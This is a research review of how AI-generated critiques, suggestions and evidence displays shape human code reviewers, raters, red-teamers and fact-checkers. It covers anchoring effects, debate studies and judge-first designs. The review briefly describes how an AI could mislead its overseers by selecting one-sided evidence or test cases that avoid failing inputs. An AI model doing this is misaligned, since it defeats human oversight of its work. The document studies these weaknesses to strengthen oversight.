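If GPT-4's reviews had left people's own searching unchanged, reviewers should have found about half of the 58% of planted issues that GPT-4 missed, for a total of around 70%. That estimate is too high, because the issues GPT-4 missed were probably harder for people too. With only 24 reviews in each group, the data are also consistent with anything from a halving to a doubling of the odds of finding a planted issue. Still, Tufano and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's review first steered people away from further searching, and the locations of the reviewers' comments support this.

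Developers reviewing code without AI help commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both groups, so the assisted reviewers' comments overlapped more. On one program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three assisted reviewers raised three. A team that assigns several people to the same code hopes they will notice different things, and showing them all the same critique undermines that.

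The extra issues GPT-4 raised were mostly minor. Two other developers rated their severity at an average of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues. One of GPT-4's comments suggested adding explanations to code that both developers considered clear enough. The planted issues it missed included a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16. As with the lease, a reviewer could confirm most of what the AI had pointed out and still approve work with a serious error.

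But these reviewers did not simply defer to the AI. They had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code, so they saved no time, even with the complete review. They were also no more confident than people without help. It seems that checking a critique carefully can take up the effort that would otherwise go into searching the rest of the work.

The evidence from peer review is thinner. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave four researchers the same AI critique of a rejected conference submission. All four could read the submission, but two did not consult it when choosing a rating. They gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed critique may have anchored all four researchers near the borderline, and that such critiques can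 influence which issues people attend to.

The suspicion is reasonable, but a single paper can't confirm it. The experiment had no group that judged the paper without the critique, and the original reviewers had also seen the authors' replies. The critique didn't make a borderline rating inevitable either, because the AI gave the paper an 8 when asked to rate it from the same critique. The experiment used an AI draft but didn't test time limits, and the work under review was human research.

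A shared critique could do more damage if different AIs also notice the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of their points, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans. No human reviewer raised about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points. One AI critique can therefore add something that a human panel would miss, but a second AI critique adds less than a second person would. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did. Some of the AI reviewers' questions were generic, and the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of more than a fifth of the papers.

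Kim and colleagues' large randomised trial at the ICML 2026 conference tested AI critiques only indirectly. It banned some reviewers from using language models and let others use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge the work. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval of about 0.07 points either way. Reviewers who were allowed to use language models wrote slightly longer reviews.

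In a survey after the ICML trial, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a forbidden use, often because of workload. The trial therefore compared two groups that both included some reviewers with AI critiques. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises an earlier analysis of ICLR reviews, which found that AI-assisted reviews scored the same papers about 0.14 points higher than human ones. Reviewers who turn to AI may be more lenient anyway. The ICML trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.14 points.

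### Telling an informed rater from a persuaded one

Informed and persuaded raters both accept a true critique, so telling them apart requires false critiques of the same length, tone and detail. If raters are scoring a summary of a lease, a false critique might claim that the summary misstates the rent. An informed rater checks the rent clause and leaves the score alone, while a persuaded rater lowers it. Across many items, informed raters should rate more accurately with true critiques and no less accurately with false ones.

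Researchers could also ask raters to mark the line in the lease that proves the error, or give them a new summary with the same kind of mistake and no critique. A rater who has learned that summaries can misstate notice periods should look for that mistake again.

A rater can pass all these tests and still miss the notice error because the critique drew their attention elsewhere. A study could isolate this effect by highlighting the deposit clause for one group, without comment, and showing another group the full critique. If both groups miss the notice error more often than blind raters do, highlighting alone is enough to explain the misses. If only the group shown the critique does, the likely cause is the critique's reassuring remark about the rest of the summary.

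A time limit should affect these outcomes differently. Confirming the deposit error takes perhaps twenty seconds when the critique cites the clause, whereas finding the notice error means reading much of the lease. Hurried raters could therefore look well informed on every point in a critique while catching far fewer of the flaws it omits. Saunders and colleagues found their benefits among labelers who were told to keep searching, but a rater with a quota has a reason to stop at the end of the AI's list, and that rater's approval may later be used to train a model.

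## Whether AI suggestions narrow what red-teamers look for

Raters and annotators judge work they are given, but red-teamers have to find problems themselves. They try many inputs on an AI system, looking for ones that make it behave harmfully, and report the failures so that the developer can fix them. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) describe red-teaming as critical thinking about how a plan could fail, and complain that AI developers have reduced it to a hunt for flaws in individual models.

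AI drafts can influence three decisions red-teamers make: which risks to examine, how to examine each one, and whether the system's response counts as harmful. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practice, notes that red-teamers often use a list of risks, such as privacy leaks or dangerous medical advice, to make the first decision. Judging a response is much like labelling, where people often adopt an AI's suggestion. Choosing what to test is different because nobody has a complete list of the ways a system can fail. If no one thinks of a risk, the final report won't show that it is missing.

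AI suggestions could help each red-teamer find more flaws while the team as a whole finds fewer. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, and each of ten red-teamers working alone has a 10% chance of finding each flaw. On average, each person finds two flaws and the team finds about 13 different ones. Now suppose an AI gives everyone suggestions that point to five of the flaws. Each person's chance of finding each of those five rises to 50%, but their chance of finding each of the other 15 drops to 2%. On average, each person now finds 2.8 flaws, but the team finds fewer than eight different ones.

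### How instructions shape what testers find

Instructions steer red-teamers before any AI makes a suggestion. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and identified 13 ways their instructions or set-ups differed. Some instructions asked for any bad behaviour, while others named one area of risk and listed its subcategories. Their length ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words.

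The team then ran a simulation in which only the instructions varied. They took instructions from five real exercises with human testers and had an AI model rewrite each set to target harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm. Each rewrite named the risk at one of three levels of detail: the general area, a category within it, or a specific harm within that category. An AI agent used each of the 45 resulting versions to make 100 attempts against each of five models, 22,500 in total. Another AI model judged the responses, 20,812 of which were usable.

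| Feature of the instructions | Attempts that drew a harmful response |
|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four features predicted success in a regression that allowed for differences between risk areas, source instructions and target models. The most detailed instructions did worst for autonomy and physical harm but best for psychological harm.

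The results for length, examples and definitions are less certain because the researchers did not vary these features independently. Each of the five source texts either had examples or lacked them, and the same was true of definitions, so any other difference between the texts could explain the gaps in the table.

In the regression, a typical change of risk area shifted the odds of a harmful response by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. These are rough estimates from three areas and five models, but they support one of the team's main conclusions, that an exercise may find few harms partly because of its instructions.

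The simulation's testers were AI agents told to follow the instructions carefully, so it does not measure human adoption. A human red-teamer can ignore a suggestion or get bored with it. The simulation measured how often attempts succeeded rather than how many distinct risks they uncovered, and an agent can raise its success rate by exploiting one weakness repeatedly. It also did not vary the time allowed. It shows that framing can shape findings when testers follow the frame, and Feffer and colleagues present it as a reason to run studies with people.

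### Evidence from design and writing

Research on creative work gives some reason to expect people to stay close to what they have seen. In a 1991 paper on "design fixation", David Jansson and Steven Smith reported that designers who saw an example tended to reuse its features, including its flaws.

AI-generated ideas can have a similar effect across a whole group. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI plot ideas made each writer's story more creative but the stories more alike. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites later studies that found the same loss of variety in collaborative writing and brainstorming.

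The loss of diversity may come from giving everyone ideas from the same source. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using 300 plots that an AI wrote while playing ten different characters. With these more varied plots, people's stories could be as diverse as those of unaided writers.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define a group's diversity as the average difference between two randomly chosen pieces of its work. If a share x of the group uses AI, its diversity is

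(1 − x)²D_H + x²D_A + 2x(1 − x)D_HA,

where D_H is the diversity of the unaided work, D_A is that of the assisted work, and D_HA is the average difference between an unaided piece and an assisted one. Suppose these are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. The group's diversity is 0.6 if nobody uses AI and 0.5 if everyone does, but 0.625 if half do. The assisted pieces resemble each other, but they differ from what unaided people produce. A red team might likewise do best by giving suggestions to only some of its members.

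In the experiments, people recruited online wrote very short stories or suggested explanations for strange events, such as stars vanishing one by one. When people edited an AI's draft, the results were better on average but less diverse than unaided work. When the AI supplied only ideas and people did the writing, the explanations were more diverse than unaided ones, but the stories were slightly less diverse. Using several models and characters to produce the AI's contributions raised diversity in most settings.

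None of these experiments involved overseeing an AI or compared different time limits. Proposing explanations is probably the closest of these tasks to red-teaming, since a red-teamer also must imagine what might be happening inside a system. It is also the task in which AI ideas increased variety, so the research on creativity doesn't clearly predict that AI suggestions would narrow what red-teamers look for.

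The comparison with writers has other limits. Differently worded tests can expose the same flaw, so variety in the text is a poor measure of the risks covered. Unlike writers, red-teamers also see how the system responds to each attempt. That feedback could lead them to drop a suggestion that isn't working, or to keep reusing one that did.

Prompts can widen the range of harms people think of. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), nearly 80% of the harms that people listed without a story fell into three of 17 categories. People who read and discussed a story covered many more categories. The entropy of their answers, which measures how evenly they are spread, was 3.70 bits, compared with 2.33 for people without a story. This is equivalent to an even spread over 13 categories instead of five. Discussion accounts for some of the difference,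 as people who only read a story reached the equivalent of about eight.

*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that shows developers AI-generated uses, affected people and harms for a planned application. Developers who used it thought of more harms than those who used existing resources, and the harms were of similar quality. Some made new connections between the AI's suggestions. Neither study compared time limits, and both asked people to anticipate harms rather than find them in a working system.

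When people looked for faults in code, by contrast, the AI-written reviews that Tufano and colleagues supplied drew them to the same places. An AI's list of faults may narrow people's search more than a story or a set of affected people does, because it identifies places to look.

### Experiments with AI-assisted red-teamers

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students, most of whom had never done red-teaming, to find failures in a shopping assistant. Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without, and about half started with the AI help. The AI suggested tests, flagged possible failures in the assistant's responses and drafted reports. The study combined an oversight task, AI drafts and a time limit, but everyone had the same limit, so it did not test the effect of time pressure.

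| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by all students | 248 | 310 |
| Testing strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Average success rate, as judged by students | 4.0% | 14.2% |

With the suggestions, the number of strategies each student used to test the assistant rose by about a third. The number of types of failure they looked for rose only slightly, and that rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The number of attempts also rose by a quarter, which explains some of the extra breadth.

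As a group, the students used every strategy and covered every type of failure on the researchers' lists in both conditions. This is weak evidence that AI suggestions don't narrow a team's coverage, because with 71 people and eight types of failure, someone could still cover each type even if attention shifted a lot. The AI also drew its suggestions from the same lists that the researchers used to measure breadth. An original idea that fitted none of the named strategies would have been counted as "other", however useful it was.

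Twenty-four students said the AI's suggestions led them to consider tests they might not have imagined, and one explained that there was too little time to think creatively. But six described being anchored by the suggestions, including one who began writing tests in a similar style. Thirty-three students used only the AI's tests, 21 used none of them, and 17 mixed them with their own.

The rise in the success rate is hard to interpret because the students judged their own results, and in the assisted condition they also saw the AI's assessment. They rated 43% of assisted attempts as high or critical severity, compared with 14% of unaided ones. Either the AI helped them find worse failures, or its assessments made similar responses seem worse. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition they came from.

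The students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word, and one admitted to not thinking much about the assisted reports. When the AI flagged a failure, the students' category matched the AI's 96% of the time, but this overstates how often they adopted the AI's view that something had gone wrong. The AI flagged failures in 275 of the 310 attempts, while the students recorded only 51 as successes. They seem to have kept the AI's category in many cases where they did not think the attempt had worked, or where the failure was not the one they were after.

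Professional red-teamers may use suggestions more freely. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) watched 11 practitioners work with an AI that rewrote their tests from the viewpoint of an imagined user and suggested further changes. The practitioners often accepted the framing of a suggestion and added their own context, and several thought of situations the AI had not mentioned. They seem to have kept their agency, although *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that over-reliance on automation can reduce it.

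One of them noticed that most of the AI's tests sounded like an outsider describing a group of people rather than a member of that group. A team that relies on such tests may miss harms that only members would recognise. Deng and colleagues did not measure coverage, and everyone did the unaided session first and had more time with the full tool, so the study cannot show whether the AI broadened or narrowed the search. Participants did real red-teaming with AI drafts, but the study did not test the effect of time pressure.

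Success rates cannot show whether AI suggestions narrow what red-teamers look for. For *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to write questions that a question-answering model would get wrong. Without AI help, 1.9% of their questions were valid and drew a wrong answer. With the most effective combination of suggested questions and answers, 9.5% did. The researchers treat this rate as an indicator of how diverse the questions were, but a hundred questions that exploit one weakness would score as well as a hundred that exploit different ones. The task was close to red-teaming, and the experiment recorded how long people took but did not vary the time allowed.

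### A test of coverage under time pressure

None of these studies compared short and long sessions both with and without AI suggestions. An experiment could randomly assign experienced red-teamers to work with or without suggestions, for either 15 minutes or two hours. The researchers would plant flaws in the system and have the AI's suggestions point to only half of them. Judges who did not know who had seen the suggestions would decide which flaws each person had found. The main outcome would be the number of distinct flaws found by teams of equal size.

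Suppose the short sessions end with 12 flaws for a blind team and 14 for an assisted one, while the long sessions end with 30 and 24. The suggestions would then have helped hurried teams, who had little time to develop their own ideas, and narrowed the search of teams with more time. The opposite is just as possible. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), people testing a language model wrote more of their own tests in the first half of a session and relied more on AI-generated ones in the second. If a deadline made red-teamers turn to the AI from the start, they might never get to their own ideas.

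As with critiques, a higher total could hide flaws that people missed because of the AI's help, so the researchers would also separately count the flaws the suggestions did not point to.

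## What to show: evidence, reasoning, verdicts or opposing arguments

An AI that checks a claim can produce search results, quotations, an explanation and a verdict, and a developer can choose which of these to show an overseer. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the options by asking people to fact-check sentences from answers that the Gemini chatbot gave users. The experiments combined a real oversight task with AI drafts but set no time limit, so they can't show how any of these displays would affect hurried raters.

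### Sending the AI's least certain items to people

The test set had 1,918 sentences. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each one, and their majority view served as the correct answer.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro the team had trained on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out short quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. In the team's example about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, it quotes one page that gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another that lists 58.8 mg per 100 grams of strawberries.

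To measure the AI's confidence, the team ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of remaining outputs with that verdict became the confidence score. If 20 of 33 outputs have the verdict "accurate", the score is 0.61.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters from the crowdworking site Prolific were right 75.1% of the time without help, and their majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences with a confidence score of 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority votes. When the team used the human verdict on those 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

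This routing does not correct the AI's confident errors. Going by these percentages, about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on sentences above the threshold, which people would not check. The team also chose the threshold using the same sentences on which it measured the 1.6-point gain, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

### Ten displays compared

The team next recruited ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked unaided and nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The evidence-only group saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. Another group saw two complete AI fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. All the raters could do their own research online.

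The table covers the 280 least certain sentences. "Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from the unaided group.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% (higher) | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
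| Evidence and reasoning | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% (no clear change) | 86% (higher) | About 45% (lower) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% (higher) | Lower |
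| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is inferred from the display's other two scores. Reasoning with a verdict therefore had a gain G of about 15 points and a harm H of about 16. Evidence alone had a smaller gain, 8 points, but raters did slightly better with it even where the AI was wrong. Because the AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, evidence alone raised overall accuracy by 6 points, while reasoning with a verdict raised it by only 2 or 3.

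If these gains and harms stayed the same as the AI became more accurate, showing a rater the AI's reasoning and verdict would be the best option only while the AI was right about 74% to 77% of the time. The rater would do better with evidence alone if the AI were less accurate than that. If it were more accurate, the AI by itself would outperform a single rater with either display, so the developer might as well leave those sentences to the AI.

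The confidence score could not help raters much here, because all 280 sentences had low scores. A score is useful when it separates reliable verdicts from doubtful ones, and the routing had already done that. Raters who saw a verdict and its confidence score still followed too many wrong verdicts, even though the screen showed little more than a 60% chance that the AI was right.

Search results alone made no clear difference, which suggests that the AI helped mainly by finding the relevant passage. A rater who sees only the quoted passage can still read it correctly even if the AI misreads it.

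The team then collected more ratings with evidence-only assistance, so that several people judged each sentence independently. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences and majority votes on 84.5%. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, significantly higher than the 89.3% from unaided votes. Majority voting added about 9 points on the uncertain sentences, more than the evidence had added for individual raters, but it takes several people's time.

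### Practised raters and other limits

The 91.3% figure partly reflects practice. The unaided votes came from the first wave, while the evidence-assisted votes came from a later one that was open to people who had already taken part. In a third wave, when raters had more experience, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. With routing, majority votes gave an overall accuracy of 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without.

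The display with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%. The same display without the confidence score had no statistically significant effect. Practised raters had probably learned to find good sources themselves, so the AI could help them less but could still mislead them. A developer who tests a display on new raters may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

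Paying raters for accuracy did not stop wrong AI verdicts from misleading them. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among raters without AI help, this bonus raised accuracy from about 61% to 67% on the sentences the AI got wrong. But seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict cut the odds of a right answer on those sentences to about a third of the unaided odds with the bonus, and to a little under half without it. Pay and feedback had a similar effect on Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

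The raters had time to read because they were paid by the hour and told to put quality before quantity. Every form of AI help increased the average time per sentence, and search results increased it most. In the larger evidence-only run, raters completed about 15 sentences an hour, or one every four minutes, whereas unaided raters in the first wave completed about 25. A rater with only one minute might not read the quotations at all. Evidence-only assistance would then be of little use, though the rater would also have no verdict to copy.

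The participants were also crowdworkers checking single sentences, a task the team chose partly because the correct answers were easier to establish. A long answer can mislead by leaving something out, and quotations that support each sentence would not reveal the omission.

A more serious limit is that the AI chose the evidence. Suppose a chatbot states that a swimming lake reopened in 2021. The AI finds a news report announcing the reopening but misses a later one saying it was cancelled. The quotation is genuine, but a rater who relies on it will approve a false sentence. The interface guaranteed that quotations matched the web pages and warned that they could still be irrelevant or untrustworthy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) lists selective evidence among the ways advanced models could manipulate judges.

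The DeepMind results don't rule this out, because many of the AI's wrong verdicts may have come with good quotations. A stricter test would give some raters a deliberately one-sided selection of quotations and compare them with unaided raters judging the same sentences.

### Explanations, sources and confidence in other experiments

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of sources from that of explanations. They asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Everyone saw an AI's answer, sometimes with an explanation, links to sources or both. The experiment had no time limit, no oversight task and no comparison group without the AI's answer.

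| Accuracy | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI's answer wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, while sources helped in both cases. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit. This fits the DeepMind finding that evidence works best without the AI's argument, although people in this study were always shown the AI's answer.

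In Kim's study, people opened a source on only 22% to 28% of the questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that in *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), 64% of participants opened both available passages for every claim. The tasks differed in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Kim's links led to outside websites, while Warren's passages opened on the same page. A developer who wants raters to read the evidence should probably show it on the same page as the task.

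Warren's 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on a claim and decided whether to use it or ask for more research, a task close to real oversight. They had five minutes per claim. The researchers added this limit and changed the question because people in early trials without a limit became so absorbed in the evidence that they neglected the AI's output. Everyone in the main experiment had the same limit, so we can't tell from the results what effect the time pressure had.

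Participants rated the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. They used it less when they also had a written explanation. But explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to spot misleading ones. A written explanation may therefore do less harm when people can open the evidence with one click and have a few minutes to check it.

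*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found stronger support for showing the AI's confidence. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law school entrance test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's verdict and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for unaided people. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

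These participants saw AI drafts but had no time limit and were not overseeing an AI. They also learned after each item whether they had been right, which could teach them how far to trust the AI, and the confidence scores ranged widely. On the uncertain sentences, DeepMind's raters had neither this feedback nor a wide range of confidence scores.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers whenever it was unsure. This made people less inclined to agree with the AI on those items but did not make them significantly more accurate overall. Doubting the AI's answer improves accuracy only if the person can then find the right one.

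### When opposing arguments help

Debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Each debater is meant to expose the other's false claims. DeepMind's version had one turn and gave raters no measurable benefit, but several other experiments had better results.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest result. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they were not allowed to read. The AI debaters had the full text, and software marked whether their quotations appeared in it. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time, and 60% with only the question and the possible answers.

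The judges in that experiment knew less than the debaters and could learn about the story only from them. DeepMind's raters, by contrast, could search the web, and DeepMind's AI was less accurate than unaided raters on the sentences where it had low confidence. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence, because a debater could otherwise invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

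Good quotations seem to matter more than having two sides. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used the same kind of task, judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after advice from one person. With AI, they were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after advice from a single adviser. The paper attributes the lack of benefit from AI debate partly to the debaters, which quoted the story less than half as densely as people did and often repeated themselves.

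Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which their 68 judges already had opinions. Judges answered first, then questioned either two opposing AI debaters or one AI adviser over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but barely changed with the single adviser, going from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The adviser's average effect was small because two large effects mostly cancelled out. When it argued for the truth, the judges' accuracy rose from about 62% to 84%, and when it argued for a falsehood, their accuracy fell from about 61% to 37%. Debate avoided most of this damage by giving judges the case for the other side. A developer whose critic is often wrong might therefore prefer two opposing critiques to one, but if the critic is nearly always right, making it argue both sides could lead raters to doubt sound criticism.

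The newest human study covers less familiar subjects. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. In the main debate experiment, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not change significantly with a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

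Guessing would score 50%, so people who read a debate ended only modestly above chance. They also started lower than the people with a single adviser, which left more room for improvement. With around a hundred people or fewer in each group, the nine-point gap between the two final scores could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues got better results by pooling several judges' answers. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further.

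All of these debate experiments used AI or human arguments in tasks that stand in for oversight, and none compared time limits. Debate also gives people a lot to read. Rahman's sessions took about 11 minutes each, and Khan's transcripts ran up to 900 words. In the DeepMind experiment, the opposing fact-checks were twice as long as any other display, and the researchers suspect that raters ignored them. A rater with a minute or two might also ignore the opposing arguments, or read only one side.

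Most of these studies also compare debate with a single adviser or with no help, not with evidence alone. The DeepMind team compared debate with evidence alone and found that evidence-only assistance was about 8 points more accurate (p = 0.003). The AI had not been trained to argue both sides, so a better debate might close the gap. But Palta and colleagues' experiment gives reason for doubt, because two-sided arguments without new evidence made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

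### Work without sources to quote

Many oversight tasks have no web page that settles the answer. For code, the closest equivalent to a quotation is the result of running the program. An AI reviewer could show the input, the program's output and the output the specification requires, without saying whether the code is acceptable.

Written explanations don't seem to help programmers much when they judge AI-written code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated condition. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. AI-written explanations gave no overall benefit. Poor explanations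 led to less accurate judgments than good ones, and to more confidence than no explanation. The task was real oversight of AI drafts, but the researchers did not compare time limits.

One function in the experiment returns the items two lists have in common, without duplicates. An incorrect assertion for it looks reasonable, but it fails when the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, because it expects two 1s and the function correctly returns one. Showing the programmer this case would reveal the problem much faster than a paragraph about how the assertion works.

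The AI can choose test cases badly, just as it can quotations. Ten passing tests are weak evidence if the AI has avoided the inputs that break the program. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) distinguishes checks that stay within the exchange with the AI, such as asking it to explain its own code, from checks that use an independent comparison, such as a known result or an earlier program. For a rater, tests that a person wrote before seeing the AI's code would be stronger evidence than tests the AI chose afterwards.

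People who can't read code need another form of evidence. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier work in which breaking a spreadsheet calculation into extra columns helped people find mistakes. They could then check the intermediate numbers without trusting a description of them. Asking people which display they trust would be a poor way to choose one. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found in a study of 34 participants that fuller explanations increased trust in an AI code reviewer, but trust did not correlate with whether people followed its recommendations.

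It is harder to choose what evidence to show when raters are judging tone. Suppose a rater has to decide whether a chatbot's reply to a grieving customer is too brisk. The AI could show the developer's written guidelines and a few similar replies that other people had rated blind, some as acceptable and some not. Highlighting the briskest sentence would be riskier, because it hints at a verdict and draws attention away from the rest of the reply. None of the experiments above tested evidence-only assistance on such a task. If the developer wants to know how the reply strikes people, rather than whether it follows the guidelines, it may be best to show raters only the conversation.

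## When to show the AI draft and what the person must do first

A rater who judges a conversation alone can still look at the AI's opinion afterwards. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes three options for when radiologists see the AI's results. In the second-reader approach, which many approved products use, the radiologist reads the images alone and then reviews them with the AI's results. In the concurrent-reader approach, the results are available during the reading. In the first-reader approach, the AI picks out suspicious areas and the radiologist makes a diagnosis from those.

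A judge-first display is the equivalent of a second reader for overseers. It shows the AI draft only after the person has recorded a judgment, which is meant to keep the draft from anchoring that judgment.

### Recording two answers

Suppose an annotator has to decide whether a chatbot's answer about a medicine is safe. The annotator reads the answer, marks it "unsafe" and gives a confidence of 2 out of 5. The system locks this first label and rating so that nobody can overwrite them, and only then shows the AI's label, "safe", with a short reason. The annotator gives a second label, which can match the first or differ from it, and a new confidence rating. The system stores both labels, both ratings and the AI's label.

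The AI must also produce its draft without seeing the person's answer, because a draft that repeats that answer is little use as a check. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), some doctors pasted their own diagnoses into a customised version of GPT-4 that was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered without seeing any doctor's diagnoses.

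The confidence rating helps show whether an annotator is abandoning a guess, which may be sensible, or often abandoning confident answers, which may be a sign of deferring to the AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved puzzles and then saw an AI's answer. On the 206 occasions when the two answers differed, the odds of adopting the AI's answer were about 42% lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. The participants did not have an oversight task.

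### What the stored answers measure

If the correct label is known, the two answers narrow down what happened, but most combinations still have more than one explanation.

| First answer | AI draft | Final answer | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person learned from the draft, or adopted it without checking |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person adopted the AI's error |
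| Right | Wrong | Right | The person saw the error, or clung to the first answer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person misjudged the draft, or clung to the first answer |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Wrong | The person made the mistake alone, and the draft may have added confidence |

Annotators' switch rates across many items are more informative than any single switch. Suppose annotators switch to the AI's answer on 70 of 100 items where they were wrong and the AI was right, and on 65 of 100 where they were right and the AI was wrong. They are barely distinguishing good drafts from bad ones, so most of their 70 corrections probably came from adopting an AI answer that happened to be right. If they switch on 70 of the first group but only 15 of the second, they are probably checking the drafts.

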